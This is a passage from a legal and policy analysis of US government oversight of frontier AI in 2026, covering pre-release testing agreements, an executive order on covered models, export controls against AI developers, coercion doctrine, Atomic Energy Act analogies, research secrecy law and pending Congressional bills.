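| Officials gave no notice or hearing | Fairly high if they could have waited | A hearing, possibly followed by the same order |
| Officials gave no adequate reasons | Moderate, but very low against export controls | A new decision with better reasons |
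| Cutting off a hosted model violates free speech | Moderate to low | A narrower order, or none |
| BIS exceeded its powers under export law | Low, because of the *ultra vires* test | The order ends |
| Banning the publication of weights violates free speech | Low if officials prove a serious danger | It can publish the weights |
| The government must pay compensation | Low, unless it takes a copy for its own use | Money |

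Evidence that officials were retaliating against a company can considerably improve its chances in court, as it did for Anthropic before Judge Lin. To claim retaliation, a company does not have to prove that model weights or outputs are speech, because its executives' public criticism of the government is plainly speech.

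## Voluntary review backed by formal powers

Most developers have never taken these objections to court because they have agreed to officials' requests. The government tests new models before release, and in June 2026 it persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch, although no statute required the company to cooperate. Officials and companies both call this voluntary, but that same month the government used export controls to take a rival's models offline within hours, and it has made every request since with that precedent in place.

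### Testing by agreement

The oldest part of the system is a set of agreements between AI developers and CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow for classified testing. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

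CAISI has no power to block a release. It can tell the developer if it finds something alarming, but the developer decides what to do. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't make the results public or include every leading developer.

In May Ball and Frazier proposed a "kick the tires" period, based on these agreements, in which developers would let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before general release. If the tests showed a threat to critical infrastructure, CAISI would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA could then use an existing emergency fund to help local governments and companies protect their networks, but only after finding that a specific, significant incident was likely to occur imminently. Ball and Frazier wanted to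 give defenders a head start. They expected developers to agree because none would want the blame for skipping a federal test before a wave of cyberattacks.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2 adopted a similar idea but put different agencies in charge. The Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, lead the design of the scheme, while the Commerce Department is only consulted. The order applies to "covered frontier models", which officials are to define through a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. As the order is worded, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

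A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. The government's access period comes before the release to those partners, so the public may wait more than 30 days. An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

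The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing is narrow. Under the Federal Register text, nothing in "this section" authorises a licensing requirement, so officials can't cite the order as authority for one. The disclaimer doesn't limit their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used export law against Claude ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so if officials tested a model for 50 days, the developer couldn't sue them for breaking the order's 30-day limit.

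### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, before officials had finished designing the scheme, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On June 26 OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies and told the government who was taking part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

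Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. But chief executive Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. The company accepted the limits because it thought they were the best route to a wider release within weeks.

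OpenAI's published tests don't suggest an emergency. The strongest version, Sol, found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some building blocks for an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI rated it below "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety policy. The limits also covered two cheaper versions, one of which performed about as well as GPT-5.5, an existing model. Officials may still have had good reasons for caution. All three versions got better at hacking when they had longer to reason, and OpenAI conceded that risk thresholds like this can't capture every way people might use a model.

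The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The limited preview had lasted 12 days by then.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework required by the June order at the start of August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and on August 4 White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. The framework isn't classified, but according to The Next Web, an official told reporters that this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. The test for covered models and the threshold they must reach are classified.

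Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, without clearly defining either. That may be broader than the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, a review could also delay the company's research. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release.

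The framework excludes open-weight models, so a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights. Few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a 30-day delay, but the review still doesn't cover the models that officials would find hardest to control later, because published weights can't be recalled.

Companies outside the process have to guess what it requires. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. In October Conner still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments among the open questions. The answer matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models before their release. On September 9 a group of advocacy organisations asked the president to publish the framework, in ARI's *Coalition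 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group.)

Keeping hacking tests secret is easy to justify, because publishing one would show attackers what to aim for and let developers train their models to do badly on it. Neither reason applies to the deadlines, the agencies involved, or the steps a company can take if it disagrees with a decision.

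### The White House accord

On September 29 the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The one-page accord covers how companies supervise themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its four parts: internal controls that track what models can do in areas such as biology and stop them from launching cyberattacks; a dedicated team to manage those controls; an outside auditor to check them; and an independent board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports. Several of the companies already did some of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei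 of Anthropic called it only "a start".

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company must do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls |
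| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The standards are also internal, so two companies could meet the same deadline with very different rules. None of the four commitments gives officials a say over whether a company releases a model.

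The pledges could still gain some legal force. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models, the FTC could treat the claim as a deceptive practice. Publicly traded companies could also face lawsuits from investors they had misled. Both risks arise from false statements about the pledges, so a company that openly abandoned its pledges would probably face neither.

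### Export controls as the penalty

After the accord, the administration set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to deal with the companies. In October it told them to report safety incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk memorandum against Anthropic, is one of its vice chairs and manages the government's relationship with the laboratories. In an interview that month (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*), he agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line and said the government had other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. As an example, he gave the June order against two Claude models, which he said came within two hours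 of Anthropic's refusal to pull one back.

Michael also cited earlier controls on encryption, but these are a poor precedent for him because they led to the court decisions that treated source code as speech. Export law lets BIS restrict a product because of the risk it poses abroad, not because its maker has been uncooperative. If BIS later sent a letter to a developer that had declined a review, the developer's lawyers would quote Michael's remark in the interview as evidence of an improper motive. The government would answer that it acted because of the danger, and that the refusal mattered only because it left the danger unresolved.

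### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system, but together the steps amount to one. The president's officials set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can have the model. Because the rules are secret, Conner writes, the administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. There is no public evidence that either has happened. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

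One argument for the present arrangement is speed. A public rule can take most of a year, whereas OpenAI and the government settled the terms for GPT-5.6 within days. Officials can also change a test as soon as models become too capable for it. They don't need a statute to make a request, because a company that agrees to one doesn't lose any legal right. Ball and Frazier add that voluntary testing suits developers because it is the approach most likely to prevent a mandatory system.

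Their argument supports the CAISI agreements much better than it supports what followed. They wanted CAISI to run "publicly disclosed, objective evaluations", but the administration chose a classified test under the NSA. They also relied on companies fearing bad publicity rather than the loss of the right to sell a product.

Conner's word "licensing" overstates the legal position. Under a licensing system, releasing a model without permission is illegal, but an American developer can still legally release one without telling anybody. In practice, the difference is small for a company that expects an export letter if it goes ahead, and OpenAI had seen Anthropic receive one two weeks before OpenAI's own launch. The complaint about missing safeguards is stronger, because a licence applicant normally gets published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal, while the developer of a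 covered model is promised at most a deadline it can't enforce.

### When a request becomes coercion

Courts sometimes treat an official request as an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban books, but it mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited distributors to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributors had technically chosen to stop selling the books.

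The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that New York's financial regulator had threatened insurers with enforcement unless they cut ties with the group. The justices unanimously let the case go ahead. They asked whether the regulator's conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts usually consider the official's tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

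The GPT-5.6 request is a close case on these factors. The two White House offices that made it don't issue export licences, and nobody has reported that they threatened OpenAI. But they work for the same president as the Commerce Department, which had just shut down OpenAI's main competitor. A similar request today would look more coercive, because Michael has since described the consequences in public.

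A lawsuit would still face serious obstacles. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* protect speech, and no court has decided whether releasing a model is speech. The developer may not want to sue, and a customer who lost access would have to prove that the government caused the loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users failed to prove this because the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts. Altman's message is good evidence that the government's request delayed GPT-5.6, but OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in stages partly because of its own uncertainty about it. Few judges could have ruled in the 12 days before the matter was resolved.

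The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't help much either. It generally allows lawsuits only over an agency's final action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences, and a request has no legal consequences. A BIS letter does, but Congress has exempted most export decisions from judicial review under the Act.

The legitimacy of these reviews therefore depends largely on whether BIS has the power it used in June. Regulators often offer to hold back a lawful penalty if a company cooperates, and courts usually regard this as ordinary bargaining. A developer that accepts a 30-day review to avoid a letter has made that kind of bargain if BIS can lawfully restrict a hosted model it considers dangerous. Otherwise, officials are obtaining the company's consent by threatening to do something illegal. The one lawsuit that might have settled the question ended when Anthropic's models became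 available again.

### What happens to a company that refuses

None of the voluntary arrangements sets a penalty for staying out. A developer could decline to take part and release its hosted model on schedule. Officials could then test the model through an ordinary customer account, or wait for a competitor to report a problem, as Amazon did with Fable. They would know less than if the developer had given them a version without safeguards, but BIS could still send a letter.

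Anthropic has refused the government twice in 2026. In February it rejected the Pentagon's contract terms and was designated a supply-chain risk. In June, by the government's account, it refused to withdraw Fable and received the export order. Fable was offline for about 18 days, not much longer than cooperation delayed OpenAI's model. But Anthropic had to cut off customers who already depended on Fable, whereas OpenAI's customers only had to wait for a new model.

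A developer could reduce the threat by verifying its customers' nationality in advance. While it fought an order like the one in June in court, a company with reliable checks could keep selling to Americans, but it would still lose its foreign customers and possibly the work of its foreign engineers.

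## The Atomic Energy Act as a model for new AI law

People who want stricter control of AI than voluntary review provides sometimes propose a new law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The Act combines automatic secrecy for one class of information, licences for nuclear facilities, and control over who may hold plutonium and enriched uranium. Congress could copy any one of these without the others, and some would suit AI much better than others.

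### Chips as the scarce material

Under the 1946 Act the government owned all fissionable material in the country. Companies have been able to own it since 1964, but they still need a licence. Controlling the material probably does more than secrecy to keep bombs out of private hands. Someone who knows how a bomb works still can't build one without several kilograms of plutonium or a larger quantity of highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes an industrial plant that is hard to hide.

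Mark and Scher compare advanced chips to fissile material and better algorithms to nuclear science. Some features of chips would make them easier to control. Few companies can make the best ones, a large training run needs thousands of them, and the data centres that hold them use conspicuous amounts of electricity. But the chips that train chatbots also forecast the weather and recommend videos, whereas plutonium has few everyday uses. Factories produce chips by the million, mostly in Taiwan, so the United States would need other governments' help to control the supply.

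The number of chips a developer needs to train an equally capable model also keeps falling as training methods improve, whereas the minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb depends mainly on physics. If the number of chips halved every year, a training run that takes 10,000 today would take 1,250 in three years, and a licensing threshold set at 5,000 would no longer cover it after two. Mark and Scher concede that AI development may eventually move from huge data centres to less specialised hardware.

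Licensing still seems the most promising part of the Act to copy, because licensing chips would at least let officials know where the largest training runs can take place. Officials would have to lower the licensing threshold regularly, and each reduction would require more universities and ordinary businesses to get licenses.

### Licensing facilities and models

The Atomic Energy Act makes it illegal to operate a nuclear reactor without a licence. Traditionally a company first obtained a construction permit and later an operating licence, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can now combine the two. Mark and Scher want similar approvals for AI before training, before a developer publishes the weights, and before customers get access to a hosted model. Before work starts, the developer would have to present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the model will be safe.

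Engineers can calculate from a design how a reactor will behave, but nobody can reliably predict from a training plan whether the finished model will be good at designing pathogens. Before approving a training run, officials could therefore assess little more than the company's security, its testing plans and its readiness to stop. The important decision would come after training, when officials could test the model.

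Nuclear licensing is also slow. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 to build two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia and received the licence in February 2012. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from public comment, White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to get approval before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. They say this approval can take up to 208 days, but their total omits the final 60-day review they list, which brings it to 268.

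Exemptions would let the regulator act faster, but they would remove the procedures that let outsiders point out mistakes. Mark and Scher also insist that the regulator support its criteria with solid evidence, which is harder to do quickly.

A licence can itself become a kind of property. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he was likely to be liable. Mark and Scher therefore suggest AI licences that expire unless the regulator renews them.

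*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, instead borrows from the Energy Department's system for sorting nuclear facilities, which relies largely on how much radioactive material a building contains. Federal agencies and the department's laboratories would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, and independent examiners would work inside AI companies. AI has no measurable quantity comparable to the amount of radioactive material, so the levels would depend on tests of what each model can do.

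The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, it would also stop upgrades and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee. Under a moratorium on construction, developers could still train models in existing data centres.

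### Automatic secrecy for AI research

Licensing a model doesn't stop someone else from using the published methods behind it. Mark and Scher argue that some AI research may become as sensitive as research on weapons of mass destruction. They propose letting designated agencies classify this research, even when it is private, and punishing people who publish it. In a later paper on enforcing such restrictions, Scher adds that if governments controlled only chips, AI progress would continue through better algorithms and data.

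Mark and Scher note that only nine countries are confirmed to have nuclear weapons and that no terrorist group is known to have one. This is weak evidence that secrecy works, since controls on nuclear material could explain most of this record. They acknowledge that the success "may be indirect". In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) presents their analysis as a starting point for further work.

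They also concede several obstacles. No agency has the power to classify private AI research, so Congress would have to create that power. A ban on publication would face the strict test for prior restraints, and in 2025 they could cite no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to the evidence that existed for the atomic bomb. Leaks spread instantly online, and someone who reads about an AI method can try it on an ordinary computer.

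Defining which AI information is secret would be harder still. Restricted Data covers three fairly specific subjects, yet the drafters of the 1946 Act struggled to separate basic science from technology. A method that makes AI training cheaper helps a company building a medical scanner as much as one building a hacking tool. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to avoid blanket bans on research and to concentrate on direct and immediate threats. This advice is hard to reconcile with the born-secret doctrine, which is a blanket rule for a whole subject. A power that followed the advice would look more like ordinary classification.

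AI also differs from nuclear technology in that companies already have the knowledge a secrecy law would cover. In 1946 most Americans who knew nuclear secrets had learned them in a government programme, and when Congress later wanted commercial reactors, officials had to give companies access to the information. Quist describes how the Atomic Energy Commission allowed 18 industry teams to study its information between 1951 and 1954, and in 1955 began issuing permits for commercial access to Restricted Data. A secrecy law for AI would require companies to obtain security clearances for their researchers, many of whom are foreign nationals, or move them to other work.

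Secrecy can also make dangerous work less safe. Quist reports an allegation that the wartime rule against sharing information between groups nearly led to an accidental nuclear chain reaction at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site where the project enriched uranium. AI researchers who couldn't read one another's results might similarly miss a danger that another team had already found.

A secrecy law works best when few people could discover the secret for themselves, as with the carbon measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940. Today researchers around the world publish AI methods, and Chinese laboratories publish both papers and model weights. An American law couldn't withdraw any of this. It might still delay the spread of a new method that only one company knew, but most companies already protect such methods as trade secrets.

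Enforcement would be difficult even if governments agreed on what to forbid, because researchers have developed many useful methods on a handful of chips. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. Scher thinks making their work illegal might reduce total effort to 1% to 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative. AI systems could also take over much of the research. They are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, though closely monitoring them would raise fewer legal objections.

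Scher's suggestions include registering research plans in advance and reviewing papers before publication. He deliberately leaves open which research governments should restrict. Governments can develop a verification system before deciding that, but a criminal law has to specify the restricted research so that researchers know what it forbids.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government already has a narrower power over private research. A 1917 statute let the Commissioner of Patents keep certain privately developed inventions secret, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made this power permanent.

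Patent Office staff show potentially sensitive patent applications to defence agencies, including the Energy Department. If an agency head decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. No judge approves the order. In peacetime it lasts for up to a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose any right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, many of them on inventions the government paid for.

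Unlike most security restrictions, these orders carry a right to compensation. An inventor whose application would otherwise have succeeded can claim for damage caused by the order and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on an amount, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. But the inventor has to prove the damage, which is difficult when nobody has been allowed to sell the product.

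An AI company can avoid all this by not applying for a patent. The other secrecy laws have different gaps:

| Law | Private research it covers | How secrecy begins | Main gap for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic Energy Act | Anything that fits the definition of Restricted Data | Automatically | Covers only nuclear subjects |
| Executive Order 13526 | Work the government owns or controls, such as research under a classified contract | An authorised official decides | Doesn't cover independent research |
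| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | The Patent Office issues an order at an agency's request | The inventor doesn't have to apply |
| Export controls | Unpublished technology going to a foreign person or country | BIS lists the technology or sends a letter | Publication usually ends the control |

### The dispute over cryptography research

The government once considered extending nuclear-style secrecy to cryptography. In the 1970s academics began to publish important work in the field, where the National Security Agency (NSA) had previously worked almost alone. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society of engineers in a letter that presenting such papers might break the arms export rules. The next year the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler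 by a group of private inventors. Both orders caused protests, and the government lifted them within months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then suggested giving his agency a power over cryptology like the Energy Department's power over nuclear information. Congress never granted that power. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group of academics and officials to look for a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but the author would have the final say. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

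Researchers went on publishing, and public cryptography now protects online banking, shopping and private messages. If Inman's law had passed, much of that work might have stayed secret or moved abroad. This is a serious warning against making a whole field secret before anyone knows what it will be good for. But the dispute was mostly about the NSA's ability to read foreign messages. A paper that gave thousands of people a working weapon would do harm much faster, and a voluntary system could not stop an author who refused to cooperate.

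### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

The same problem arose in cryptography on December 5, 2026. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

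No federal law appears to have required the companies to tell the government or to keep their methods secret. The discoveries weren't nuclear, and a company's independent research isn't classified just because it is dangerous. A secrecy order would have required a patent application. The federal statute on disclosing secrets about codes and ciphers, 18 U.S.C. 798, covers only classified information, so it might apply to anything classified that officials told the companies in reply, but not to what the companies had found on their own.

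Export law covers some technology for defeating encryption, so the companies might have needed a licence to share details with foreign staff, though it generally doesn't stop publication. Officials could have demanded information under the Defense Production Act, but only if they had known what to ask.

If either company had wanted to publish, the government would have had to ask a judge for a prior restraint. Its case would have been unusually strong if the paper had contained a practical attack on encryption still in use, because criminals could have used the attack immediately. It would have been weaker if the paper had only described a mathematical flaw that nobody yet knew how to exploit.

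The arrangement worked because both companies were willing to stay silent. Since each made its discoveries separately, a third developer could probably do the same, and might publish. Secrecy can give banks and governments time to replace vulnerable algorithms, but it won't last indefinitely. A narrow law could require a developer to report such a discovery and keep it confidential for a fixed period, with a judge deciding on any extension. Such a law would be much easier to defend in court than automatic secrecy for AI research.

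### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). None of the leading proposals appears to create a secret category of AI research.

The harshest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, and would pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

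*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, threatens companies with a "corporate death penalty" and individuals with up to 20 years in prison. It likens the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Twenty years is the maximum for taking part in a foreign terrorist group's nuclear weapons programme, but the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for knowingly helping to develop an atomic weapon without authorisation.

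The bill's definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem. According to the sponsors' summary, it includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The criticism seems fair on this wording, since the leading models already match people at a very wide range of mental work. If so, the permanent ban would cover products that millions of people use, and the temporary pause would have little left to apply to. A criminal law this vague would also be open to challenge for not telling developers what is illegal.

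The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to ordinary regulation. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The Department is a sensible choice because it has classified laboratories and staff who already know nuclear secrets. But as introduced, the bill requires testing and does not clearly require a model to pass. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, presumably this one.

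Senate negotiators have discussed stronger powers in a draft that would let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were meeting this duty. Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) describes a separate Senate measure that concerns only disclosure.

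| Proposal | What it would forbid or require | Who would enforce it | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Forbid superintelligence; pause other advanced AI, then require approval before deployment | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced September 2026; not passed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Forbid releasing the largest models without federal testing | Energy Department | Introduced September 2025; not passed |
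| Senate negotiators' draft | Require reasonable care; let the government block unsafe models | Probably the Commerce Secretary, with challenges in federal court | No published text in mid-September 2026 |
| Senate disclosure measure | Require certain AI companies to disclose information | Federal Trade Commission | Senators moving it forward in September 2026 |

The negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, as Stan reports, so it could lose support from people who want strict rules. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition asks for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, but wants states to remain free to go further. The ban on superintelligence is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Any bill that hasn't become law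 when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
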